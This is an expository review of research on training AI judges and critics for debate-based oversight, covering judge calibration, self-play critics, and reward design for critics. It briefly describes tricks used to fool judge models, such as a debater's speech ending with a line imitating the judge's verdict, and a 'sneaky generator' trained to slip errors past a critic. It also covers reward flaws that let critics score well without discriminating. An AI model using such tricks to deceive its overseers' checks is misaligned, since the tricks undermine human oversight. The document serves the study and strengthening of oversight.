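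About two-thirds of the improvement from 0.29 to 0.17 could have come from lowering the judge's confidence, without improving its judgment. A judge that is right 69% of the time and always reports 100% confidence scores 0.31, and the untrained judge was close to that. If it had reported 69% confidence in every verdict, it would have scored 0.21. A judge that is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence scores 0.19. The trained judge did better than that, which means it was more confident on debates it got right than on those it got wrong.

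Training also made the preliminary judge resistant to two simple tricks. In one, the team made the debater with the wrong answer begin and end its speech by restating the question and that answer. In the other, the speech ended with a line that imitated the judge's output and declared the debater the winner. Each trick raised the untrained judge's error rate by 10 points, but neither had any effect after training. The judge's bias towards consultants also disappeared. This is some evidence against the worry that training only teaches a judge new quirks, although it covers only two tricks.

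The fix for the judge's sycophancy didn't transfer perfectly to a new consultant, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had learned by imitating transcripts. The final judge believed this consultant only 36% of the time, though the consultant was again right half the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the new consultant was either less skilled than those in the judge's training data or just different from them. A judge can evidently be calibrated on the consultants it trained on but too suspicious of a new one.

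### Why the name worked better than the percentage

The trained judge writes a debater's name and then a percentage. We can measure its confidence by that percentage or by the probability the model assigned to each debater's name just before writing one. Arnesen and colleagues had trained the judge to produce sensible percentages, but the name probabilities were better calibrated. This surprised the team, who suggested that the uncertainty in the human percentages had somehow carried over to the choice of name.

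There is a simpler explanation. Suppose the training data contain 100 debates that look alike to the judge, and that people ruled for Debater A in 70 of them. If the judge gives the name "Debater_A" probability $p$, fine-tuning penalises it on average by

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is smallest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.39, because the 30 debates that the judge was nearly sure about and got wrong each incur a large penalty. So the ordinary training objective pushes the name's probability towards the share of similar debates in which that side won, as calibration requires. The labels don't need to include percentages for this to happen.

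Training has no such effect on the percentage the judge writes. The model learns to imitate "72" as text, and training doesn't penalise "99" more than "71" for being further from 72. The judge learns how people tend to write down their confidence, including their use of round numbers. Even perfect imitation would give calibrated percentages only if those people were calibrated.

### Which labels teach the better lesson

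In preliminary work, the New York team found that human labels gave a better-calibrated judge than known answers did. By the same reasoning as above, known answers should have given the best calibration, since they pull the name's probability towards how often a side is actually right instead of how often people believe it. The team's explanation was that known answers come without a confidence attached.

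Mistakes in the human labels may also keep the judge from becoming overconfident. With only a few hundred examples and more than one pass through them, a model can learn to be nearly certain of every label. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the best a judge can do on the clearest debates is to assign a probability of 90%. That is a useful correction for an overconfident model like GPT-4-Turbo, but it would distort the judgments of a model that was already well calibrated. On a much larger dataset, training on known answers might well work better.

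Human verdicts and known answers are inaccurate as labels in different cases. In the debate about Dan and Blote, a careful person who followed the instructions and ignored unverified quotations could reasonably have chosen the factory. That verdict is wrong about the story but fair as a response to the transcript. The known answer, B, is right about the story, but using it as the label trains the judge to prefer a speech whose main evidence had failed the check. Whenever the honest debater argues badly, a judge trained on known answers is rewarded for siding with the worse argument, and the easiest way to earn that reward is to detect any cues that reveal which side is honest.

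Human verdicts come closer to measuring who argued better on the evidence shown, and people can give them on questions that have no answer key. But a person has to judge every transcript, and the verdicts reflect whatever people find convincing. A judge model can average out careless mistakes because they are random. If people consistently fall for fluent speeches, however, the model will learn to do the same, and its calibration against human verdicts won't reveal the problem.

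The two experiments don't show whether known answers or human verdicts are better for training a judge, because they used different models, debaters and test questions. Anthropic's judge gained 4.6 points with known answers, and the New York judge gained 5 with human verdicts in a preliminary result. The only direct comparison of the two methods is also preliminary and concerns calibration. A developer with an answer key and a small budget would probably do best to train on known answers, check the judge's confidence separately, and reserve human effort for questions without a key.

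### Later work and open questions

No debate project seems to have trained a judge since these two. Carro and colleagues, reviewing the field in October 2026, list three projects that used debate to train models, and only the one by Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge. The other two, both from 2026 and both on mathematics, kept the judge fixed while the debaters learned. One of these is Kenton and colleagues' work on reward hacking.

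The same researchers ran a side experiment that was close to training a judge. They took the model that normally attacked solutions and rewarded it for correctly classifying frozen solutions as right or wrong, using the answer key. It reached what they call "reasonable validation performance". When they instead rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. The first result suggests that a current model can learn to assess mathematics from known answers. But the model read each solution without an opponent's speech, so the result doesn't show whether it could learn to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment by Lang, Huang and Li, who fine-tuned a weak supervising model on material that stronger debaters had written. This is closer to training a judge on debates,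 though its purpose was to help the weak model supervise a strong one.

The largest gap is that both trained judges worked on a single kind of question. Anthropic's team thought the main obstacle to better results was a lack of tasks and data. They proposed training the judge on several tasks with answer keys, freezing it, letting the debaters practise on a new task, and checking whether the judge's verdicts there are reliable. A developer would need to know something very close to this before using a trained judge on questions without an answer key. Nobody appears to have run this test.

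Training on QuALITY may also teach a judge a habit that is unhelpful on other tasks. The judge can't see the story, so it has to decide which debater to believe. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with code and logic puzzles, the judge could see everything, and debate helped only the judges that treated an objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the judges checked far less once an opponent had spoken, and mostly just noted the disagreement. Training on QuALITY would make that worse, if it had any effect. A judge meant for mathematics or code should probably train on transcripts where it can check the claims.

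Claude 2 and GPT-4-Turbo are also old models with obvious faults that training could fix, so we can't use a five-point gain over them to predict the gain over a model from 2026. Overconfidence is the fault most likely to remain in newer models, because it was still common among the prompted judges that Tian and colleagues tested in 2025.

Neither experiment measured whether the judge could recognise sound reasoning. Both scored it on the answer alone, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge was just as accurate after one speech a side as after two, although the second speech is where debaters can expose each other's errors. The judge was also right 75% of the time when it read paired speeches by consultants who never saw each other's arguments, against 77% for real debates. Either the debaters were poor at rebuttal or the judge made little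 use of it. In both cases, the judge seems to have got most of its accuracy from comparing the evidence on each side, which it could do well without being able to identify which step of an argument fails. Testing for that ability would require right answers with bad arguments and wrong answers with good ones, and debaters who are simply trying to win can't be relied on to produce them.

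## Making harder training examples

Because debate transcripts rarely show a critic which step of an argument fails, several teams have made their own examples, mostly in mathematics.

### Why transcripts run short

Labelling takes the most work. A verdict on a debate covers the whole exchange, while a step-level label records whether one step is right. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), expert mathematicians labelled every step of 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems. The 1,860 labels took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step.

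Labels also go out of date as debaters improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers and found that errors by stronger models were harder to detect. *Hard2Verify* suggests how large the effect could be. One critic trained to grade mathematical steps scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older test, where the solutions came from weak and mid-level models. On solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 37.3. The problems were also harder, so stronger models explain only part of the drop.

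Easy errors take little effort to produce, but a critic learns little from them. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing attempts that earned different rewards. If the critic catches an error on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward, and comparing them does not show how to improve.

### The Self-Play Critic

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model, the "sneaky generator", to make errors and another, the critic, to catch them. Both began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model.

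Each copy first learned the basics of its job from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of 800,000 solution steps with human labels. PRM800K includes many pairs of right and wrong steps that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 described a way to turn the right step into the wrong one, and the generator learned to imitate 13,000 of these conversions.

For the critic, the team used a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek's much larger R1. The distilled model wrote long criticisms of steps from PRM800K, and a GPT-4 model shortened them. The team kept only the criticisms whose verdict matched the human label. This left about 21,800 criticisms, 9,400 of correct steps and 12,400 of wrong ones. The team had started with equal numbers, so the distilled model was evidently better at rejecting wrong steps than at accepting correct ones.

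The game then went as follows:

1. One of three solver models writes solutions to a problem. The team takes a solution with the right answer and picks one of its steps at random.
2. The generator chooses a type of error (faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, a wrong rule or a wrong approach) and rewrites the step.
3. The same solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.
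4. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the altered step, then writes a short criticism and a verdict.
5. If the critic catches the error, it earns 1 and the generator loses 1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed. The generator also loses when its alteration does too little damage to count.

The critic sees unaltered steps as well, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

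Suppose a shop raises a $50 price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The solver has worked out that the price rises to $60. Its next step is "The cut is 20% of $60, which is $12", which leads to the right answer, $48. The generator changes this to "The cut is 20% of the $50 price, which is $10", which leads to $50. If the solver reaches $48 in seven of eight attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one, the altered step goes to the critic.

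The arithmetic in the altered step is correct, so a critic that only checks sums will miss the error. To catch it, the critic has to check that the cut is applied to the new price. The team discards the example if any of the eight attempts from the altered step still reaches $48.

### Matching the opponents

After one round of training, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. When the team trained on data from that pairing, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of human-labelled mathematical solutions, fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. The team then paired the improved generator with the original critic, and the generator fooled it 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on the data from both rounds gave an accuracy of 77.7%.

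Chen and colleagues compare this to chess, where people improve most against players near their own level. Their result fits that explanation, but they also suspect the failed run overfit. Going back to the original critic may also have helped by itself.

Two other ablations, experiments that each remove one ingredient, concern the rewards. The critic wrote four criticisms of each altered step, and the team paired the critic's right verdicts with its wrong ones on the same step. Without this pairing, the first round reached 75.0% instead of 76.8%. The generator learned from harmless alterations as well as from those the critic caught. When the team left out the harmless ones, 12.1% of the generator's alterations ruined the solution, compared with 21.5% before the game began and 33.6% after two full rounds.

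The generator got better at deception only in the first round, though. Its win rate against the original critic rose from 20.6% to 32.5% after that round, then fell to 30.3% after the second. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the two models would keep improving each other over more rounds.

### What the critic learned

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so guessing scores 50%. DeltaBench, their third test, contains long chains of reasoning from models such as R1.

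| Model | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.1% | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Distilled R1, 7B, prompted | 75.2% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Step scorer trained on PRM800K | 69.7% | 73.6% | 58.5% |
| Self-Play Critic before the game | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| After one round | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| After two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |

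The final critic outperformed the distilled R1 model that drafted its first training examples, but much of its improvement depended on human labels. On PRM800K, it scored 23 points higher than the prompted base model. Training on criticisms checked against human labels accounts for 18 of those points, and the game for only five. The team presents the method as removing the need for manual step labels, which is true of the game but not of the training data that made it possible.

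The averages also don't show that the game mostly reduced false alarms, although it was designed to teach the critic to detect subtle errors. On PRM800K, the share of correct steps the critic accepted rose from 67.8% before the game to 74.8% after it, while the share of wrong steps it caught rose only from 74.2% to 76.9%. On DeltaBench, the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, so the whole improvement came from accepting more correct steps. Fewer false alarms help a solver that would otherwise rewrite good steps, but a critic that misses nearly half the errors in long reasoning would be a risky source of rewards.

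When Qwen2.5-32B rewrote the steps that the critic rejected, its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five solutions, without the critic, gave 82.0%, and combining the two methods gave 85.2%.

### Testing the labelling rule

Labelling a step by whether solvers can still succeed from it is much cheaper than asking a mathematician. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports using about 23,040 GPU-hours to label about a million steps this way, with eight attempts per step, or about 83 GPU-seconds per step. But this method can miss an unsound step if solvers can still succeed after it.

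If the generator altered a step that simplifies 16/64, replacing "divide top and bottom by 16" with "cancel the sixes", the solver would still succeed because the answer is still 1/4. The rule would treat the alteration as a failure, so the critic would never see it and the generator would lose a point. Training therefore steers the generator away from fallacies that happen to give the right result, even though a critic of reasoning especially needs to recognise them.

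These fallacies can also be labelled as correct steps in the data, because the team takes its correct steps from solutions with right answers. *ProcessBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to school-level problems, 18.8% of those to problems like the ones Chen and colleagues trained on, and 51.8% of those to the hardest set. Most steps in such solutions are still correct, so the share of mislabelled steps would be lower.

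A sound step can also fail the test. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, point out that a step that merely restates the problem can be correct and still leave the solver unlikely to finish. If the generator replaced a useful step with a true but useless one, the solver might fail every time, and the rule would label the new step wrong. They score separately whether a step is correct and whether the solution so far is likely to succeed. A solver can use both scores when searching for an answer, but a critic of soundness should learn only whether the step is correct.

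Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three kinds of step label by training critics on each and testing how well they found the first error on ProcessBench:

| Source of the labels | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a solver could still succeed | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| A larger model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 |
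| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The critic trained on human labels performed best, with less than a third of the data. This result is a reason for caution about the Self-Play Critic's rule, though it doesn't test that rule directly. Zhang and colleagues called a step wrong if all eight attempts from it failed. Chen and colleagues also require success from the original step, which excludes problems that are too hard for the solver. This is an improvement, because *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that solver-based labels mark correct steps as errors mostly on problems the solver rarely gets right.

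Stronger solvers can notice an error and repair it. When they do, the self-play game loses a good example but doesn't create a false label. More examples will be lost if developers train solvers to recover from corrupted reasoning, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) does. A rule that requires the solver to fail every time would then discard many real errors and keep only those the solver can't repair.

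As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples on which the solver-based label and the larger model's label put the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data, and a critic trained on that subset did roughly as well as one trained on all of the larger model's labels.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, ran a similar game with a different check. Their software compares the altered step's wording, names, numbers and order of operations with those of a reference solution. This could catch the cancelled sixes, but it could also mark a valid method as wrong if the reference doesn't use it. They report that their critic raised solvers' accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier trained critic. A plain average of the main scores they print for four solvers gives a gain closer to two points.

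In formal logic, a developer can test whether a step follows from earlier steps. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a correct chain of steps, corrupt one, and use a theorem prover to confirm that the new conclusion doesn't follow. When the error is in the step's form, such as using a rule backwards, they check the form instead, because the conclusion may happen to be true.

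Critics trained on these examples chose better solutions to logic problems. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with a Llama model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with a Qwen model. The training transferred weakly to mathematics, where the Llama model's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2. The method also works only on arguments with an explicit logical form, which rules out most debates about a story or a medical article.

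Researchers have tried to play the game without an automatic checker. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) applies it to detecting invented facts and uses a frozen copy of the detector to reward the generator, so the examples can only be as good as that copy's judgment.

### Pooling criticisms from several models

Before self-play, developers commonly trained critics to imitate criticisms written by GPT-4, so the critics learned its mistakes too. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, tried to reduce the influence of those mistakes by using several models. For their method, MultiCritique, they first had eleven models answer 10,700 questions and tasks. They kept a weak, a middling and a strong answer to each, 32,100 in all.

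Four models then separately listed the flaws in every answer, because the team had found that models are easily influenced by each other's criticisms. GPT-4 graded each alleged flaw, discarded or corrected the bad ones, and merged the rest into a single criticism. The team also built 19,700 pairs of better and worse criticisms for reinforcement learning, filtered by the quality of the resulting revisions.

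Training on the merged criticisms raised a 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 24.7 to 75.2 on CriticBench, which tests whether a critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning raised the score only slightly more, to 75.7, compared with 78.8 for GPT-4.

Pooling explains little of that jump. The same model reached 67.8 when trained on an older set of GPT-4 criticisms, so its starting score was low partly because it had hardly learned the task. In a direct comparison on another benchmark, the correlation with human ratings was 0.597 after training on the pooled criticisms and 0.585 after training on GPT-4's criticisms alone. GPT-4 also graded and merged the criticisms, so an error it shared with the other models could remain in the training data.

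The mixture of answers may matter more than the mixture of critics. A critic trained on weak, middling and strong answers did better than critics trained on only one of those levels. Its performance levelled off after about 12,000 examples, which suggests that a developer should look for more variety before adding more examples.

### Letting agents debate the labels

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses debate to check the labels on training data for guardrails, small models that check whether an assistant has broken a rule. Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, a vendor. The developer supplies the rule and a few unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini lists the ways cases can vary, then writes a borderline case to fit a randomly chosen label.

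An "advocate" always defends the label. Two judges assess the case over at most two rounds, and the example enters the training set only if both agree with the label. Otherwise the generator revises the case in response to their objections and tries again.

One rule concerned customers who repeat a message three times. The generator wrote a conversation in which a customer asked whether adding selections to a bet raises the payout, then whether it lowers the payout, then what happens when selections are removed. The conversation was labeled as not repetitive. The judges disagreed because the three questions could be read as rewordings of a single question, so the generator replaced part of the conversation with a clearly different question.

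With 1,000 such examples per rule, a small model improved greatly on test cases that people had written or labelled:

| Rule | GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | GPT-4.1-nano, trained | GPT-5-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 94% |
| Privacy | 70% | 87% | 87% |
| Following a plan's instructions | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| Health advice | 80% | 89% | 73% |

On three of the four rules, the trained model did about as well as GPT-5-mini, which had written and judged its training data. It did clearly better only on the rule about health advice. The method therefore mostly brought a cheap model up to the level of a more expensive one.

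In an ablation, accuracy was 85% when a debate checked the labels, 58% with no check, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. But Mazza and Levi didn't test two judges voting without an advocate, so the benefit may come from the second opinion rather than the argument.

Reasoning is also a harder case than policy, because two judges can agree that a proof is valid and both be wrong, whereas their agreement on what counts as repetition helps settle what the rule means. An advocate who never gives way may also persuade both judges to accept a false label. A developer training a critic this way should have human experts or a proof checker check a sample of the accepted labels.

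### What a data set needs

The following requirements draw on these experiments, but some are judgments that nobody seems to have tested on debates.

- Use roughly equal numbers of right and wrong arguments, and measure accuracy on each separately. Chen and colleagues and Mazza and Levi both aimed for balance, though neither tested the alternative. Prompted models show why it matters: Llama-3.1-8B rejected 81% of the correct steps in PRM800K, while Pandit and colleagues found that weak critics accepted nearly every step on olympiad problems.

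- Include authors of different abilities. Lan and colleagues found that mixed answers made a better critic, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong models make the errors that are hardest to detect. For agents that work together, *Aegis* (2025) offers a model: 9,533 records from six agent frameworks, with 14 kinds of inserted error.

- Make the wrong arguments plausible, and let some of them reach the right answer. The failed pairing in the self-play experiment supports the demand for plausibility. Including right answers with bad reasoning is a judgment, based on how often *ProcessBench* found them. Realistic errors may still not be enough: in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), inserted errors covered at least 95% of the models' natural ones, yet training on them didn't teach the models to correct themselves.

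- Add correct arguments that look weak, such as terse proofs, unusual methods and clumsy speeches for the right side. This too is a judgment. Zhou and colleagues found that critics recognise correct solutions less often when the problem is hard, but they didn't train a critic on such cases. The label should say whether the reasoning is sound.

- Keep some debaters out of training altogether, preferably a whole family of models, and test the critic on them. The drop that Pandit and colleagues measured is one reason. Another is the judge trained by Arnesen and colleagues, which became too suspicious when it met an unfamiliar consultant.

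## Choosing what the critic is rewarded for

In reinforcement learning, a critic improves only at what its reward measures. For example, suppose an agent is asked for the final price after a shop raises a $50 price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The agent answers $50, but the right answer is $48. A developer could reward the critic for calling the answer wrong, for writing a criticism that leads the agent to correct its answer, or for answering $48 itself when the agents it reviewed said $50.

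Each reward favours a different kind of critic. If the critic is rewarded for a correct verdict, it can earn the full reward by correctly saying "wrong" with no explanation, which gives the agent little to work with. If it is rewarded when the agent then reaches $48, "Check every step again" might succeed even though the critic has found no error. If it is rewarded for answering $48 itself, it can solve the problem without reading the agents' work.

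*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that these rewards can fail to distinguish. A discriminating critic can tell right answers from wrong ones, while a helpful critic gives feedback that improves the next answer. A critic that produces a score has to be discriminating.

### Rewarding the critic through another agent's revision

Xi and colleagues paired the critic with an "actor", the model that answers the questions:

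1. The actor answers a mathematics question.
2. The critic judges each step and the final answer, then suggests changes.
3. The actor reads the criticism and answers again.
4. Software compares both answers with the answer key.

The actor and the critic start from the same small Qwen2.5 model. The critic first learns to imitate example criticisms, and reinforcement learning then updates only the critic.

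The team began with rewards that depend only on the actor's two answers, as some earlier methods had done. They tried three versions:

| Reward | Stays right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of these rewards worked well. The rewards for final correctness and improvement made the critic too cautious, so the actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but fixed few additional wrong answers. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but kept making right ones wrong. In every case, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

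Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards target helpfulness and overlook discrimination. To see how this can happen, suppose an objection leads the actor to fix a wrong answer 20% of the time and to make a right one wrong 40% of the time, while approval leaves the answer unchanged.

- **Final correctness:** If an answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, approving it earns 0.40 on average. Objecting earns 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36. The critic does better by approving an answer that is probably wrong.
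- **Correction:** If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, approving it earns 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Objecting earns 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.15. The critic does better by objecting to an answer that is probably right.

The best verdict therefore depends on how the actor reacts to criticism, as well as on whether its answer is right. The rewards for final correctness and improvement had similar effects because the improvement reward is just the final-correctness reward minus the score of the actor's first answer. That score is already fixed when the critic starts writing, so subtracting it does not change which criticism is best.

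### Rewarding the verdict first

Xi and colleagues then split the training into two stages. In the first, the only reward is for a right verdict on the actor's original answer. The second stage adds a reward for the revision:

$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is right, $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if the verdict is right, and $\beta_1$ sets the weight of the verdict. The paper gives this weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another. A further penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage behaviour.

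To measure helpfulness alone, the team also ran a test in which a perfect checker identified the wrong answers, so that the critic only had to help fix them. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a 7-billion-parameter actor and critic:

| Critic's training | Right verdicts | Actor's accuracy after revision | Accuracy with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 45.7% | – |
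| Imitation only | 67.6% | 51.8% | 55.7% |
| Revision reward (Retroformer) | 68.0% | 52.3% | 55.6% |
| Revision reward (CTRL) | 71.4% | 53.9% | 57.6% |
| Critique-RL | 85.2% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Rewarding only the revision improved the accuracy of the critic's verdicts by at most four points over imitation, while Critique-RL improved it by almost 18. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Retroformer critic gave the right verdict 77.1% of the time and the Critique-RL critic 90.4%. The actor was right on 75.7% of those problems, so a critic that approved every answer would have been right almost as often as the Retroformer critic.

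Critique-RL also produced the most helpful criticism, probably because a critic has to find an error before explaining it. But the two abilities can improve separately. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the first stage raised the share of correct verdicts from 66.5% to 78.7%, while the actor's accuracy after revision rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage raised these figures to 82.8% and 48.6%.

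Training for helpfulness can also undo what the critic has learned about verdicts. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the 3-billion-parameter critic was right in 68.2% of its verdicts after the first stage. After a second stage without the verdict reward and the penalty, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, about the same as before any reinforcement learning.

The trained critic was much weaker on hard problems. In a separate experiment on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the actor was right only 6.7% of the time. The critic trained by imitation also gave the right verdict 6.7% of the time, the same as if it had accepted every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 30.1%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 93.3%. Even after that gain, the critic must still have accepted at least two-thirds of the wrong answers.

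Xi and colleagues also tried the method on news summaries, where the critic gives a score from 1 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The reward depends on how close that score $s$ is to a target $s^*$:

$$r_{\text{dis}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|s - s^*|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error that still earns anything. The average error fell to 0.98 points, compared with 2.77 for a prompted model of the same size. The targets came from another reward model, so the critic learned to predict that model's opinion. To train a critic of reasoning in this way, a developer would need soundness scores that deserve to be copied.

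### Learning to write and score together

Reward models, which score responses for use in training other models, usually return a number without an explanation. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, a method that trains a reward model to write a critique first and then base its score on both the response and the critique.

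The training data are pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. For mathematics, the better response is one that reached the right answer. The method works as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-70B writes ten criticisms of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The team keeps a pair only if the better response has the higher average score.
3. The same model either ranks the criticisms, so that only the best two remain, or combines them into summaries.
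4. The model learns both to write these criticisms and to predict a score.

Combining the two tasks is awkward because a model learns to write better criticisms from several passes through varied examples, but tends to overfit if it practises scoring for more than one pass. Yu and colleagues therefore change the balance during training:

$$L = \lambda\,\ell_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{score}}$$

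In the first of two passes through the data, $\lambda$ is 1, so the model learns only to write. In the second, $\lambda$ falls steadily to 0.1, shifting most of the weight to the scores. Keeping $\lambda$ constant or teaching the scores first gave worse results.

The paper reports gains of 3.7% to 7.3% on RewardBench, a test of whether a model prefers the better of two responses. That range covers two comparisons:

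| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, prompted | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| Standard reward model, same training pairs | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Critic-RM, summarised criticisms | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| Critic-RM, ranked criticisms | 90.5% | 90.6% |

The gain is 3.7% to 4.7% over the standard reward model and 6.2% to 7.3% over the prompted Llama model. These seem to be relative increases. In percentage points, the gains in the table are 3.2 to 4.1 and 5.5 to 6.4.

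Most of Critic-RM's improvement over the standard reward model came from safety questions. On reasoning, the gain was only 0.9 to 2.6 points, and the prompted Gemini model still did better. Averaging the scores from 32 criticisms raised both versions of Critic-RM to 91.6% on reasoning, but took much more computation per answer.

Yu and colleagues also tested the criticisms directly on CriticBench, the benchmark that Lan and colleagues used for their pooled criticisms. Critic-RM's F1 score for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 88, compared with 80.8 for the prompted model it started from. When a small Llama model revised its answers using Critic-RM's criticisms, its accuracy was about 74%, compared with 67% with the prompted model's. So training improved both discrimination and helpfulness in this case.

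Critic-RM's scores have a drawback for judging soundness, because the scoring loss depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$\ell_{\text{score}} = -\ln \sigma(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. If the better response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. The model therefore learns which argument is better, but nothing in this loss teaches it what score a sound argument should get. If both arguments are unsound, one of them still comes out ahead.

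### Rewarding a right answer where the others failed

In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for critics that review a group of answers. Three "generators" answer a mathematics problem, then three critics read all the answers and write their own. The system's accuracy is the average accuracy of the critics' answers.

During training, each critic's answer receives an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

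$$A_C = 2\,(R_{\text{acc}} - \text{acc}_G) + R_{\text{len}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of generators that were right. $R_{\text{len}}$ favours short answers. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 for right answers and is never positive for wrong ones. Leaving length aside, the advantages are:

| Generators | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
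|---|---|---|
| One of three is right | 2 × (1 − 1/3) = +1.33 | 2 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.67 |
| Two of three are right | 2 × (1 − 2/3) = +0.67 | 2 × (0 − 2/3) = −1.33 |

The critic gets twice the reward for a right answer when most of the generators are wrong. Pulici and colleagues intend this to teach critics to correct the group instead of copying it.

The formula probably does less than that. In both rows, the critic's reward is 2 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, so its incentive to be right is the same whatever the generators did. As with the improvement reward in Critique-RL, the subtracted number is fixed before the critic writes anything. In standard reinforcement learning theory, subtracting such a number does not change what the model learns on average, though it can make training more or less noisy.

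The results fit that reading. Accuracy across five benchmarks was 41.9% with the trained agents and 39.9% with untrained copies in the same roles. But critics trained with an ordinary advantage did only 0.8 points worse than those trained with the new formula, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often the critics corrected the generators' consensus. Their critics did so on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model and 19.3% for another model with no critic training. Those differences are small, and the measure doesn't count the times the critics changed a right answer to a wrong one.

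### Better answers without better scores

The critics in MADA-RL return answers, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they can score another agent's reasoning. Other work on training agents to debate has the same problem.

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained critics to select or write the best answer without using an answer key. Several agents debated each problem, and the majority's final answer served as the label. The critics learned from agents that switched to the majority's answer and from agents that held it from the start. Over five rounds of training, the accuracy of a team built on Microsoft's Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% on competition problems. If most of the agents make the same mistake, the critics learn to make it too.

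Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *ACC-Collab*, come closer to training a reviewer, because one agent answers and a separate critic comments. They measure the value of a comment by simulating the next round of discussion several times and counting how often it ends in the right answer. To find useful comments, they tell one copy of the critic to argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one. They then use preference training to make the critic favour comments that make a right answer more likely.

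The trained critics disagreed more readily, but not always for good reasons. In one published example about when hurricane season starts, the actor gave the wrong answer and the trained critic argued for the right one. The critic argued partly that a peak in late summer contradicts a start in spring, but a season can start in spring and peak later. If the comment led the actor to the right answer, the critic would still be rewarded for it.

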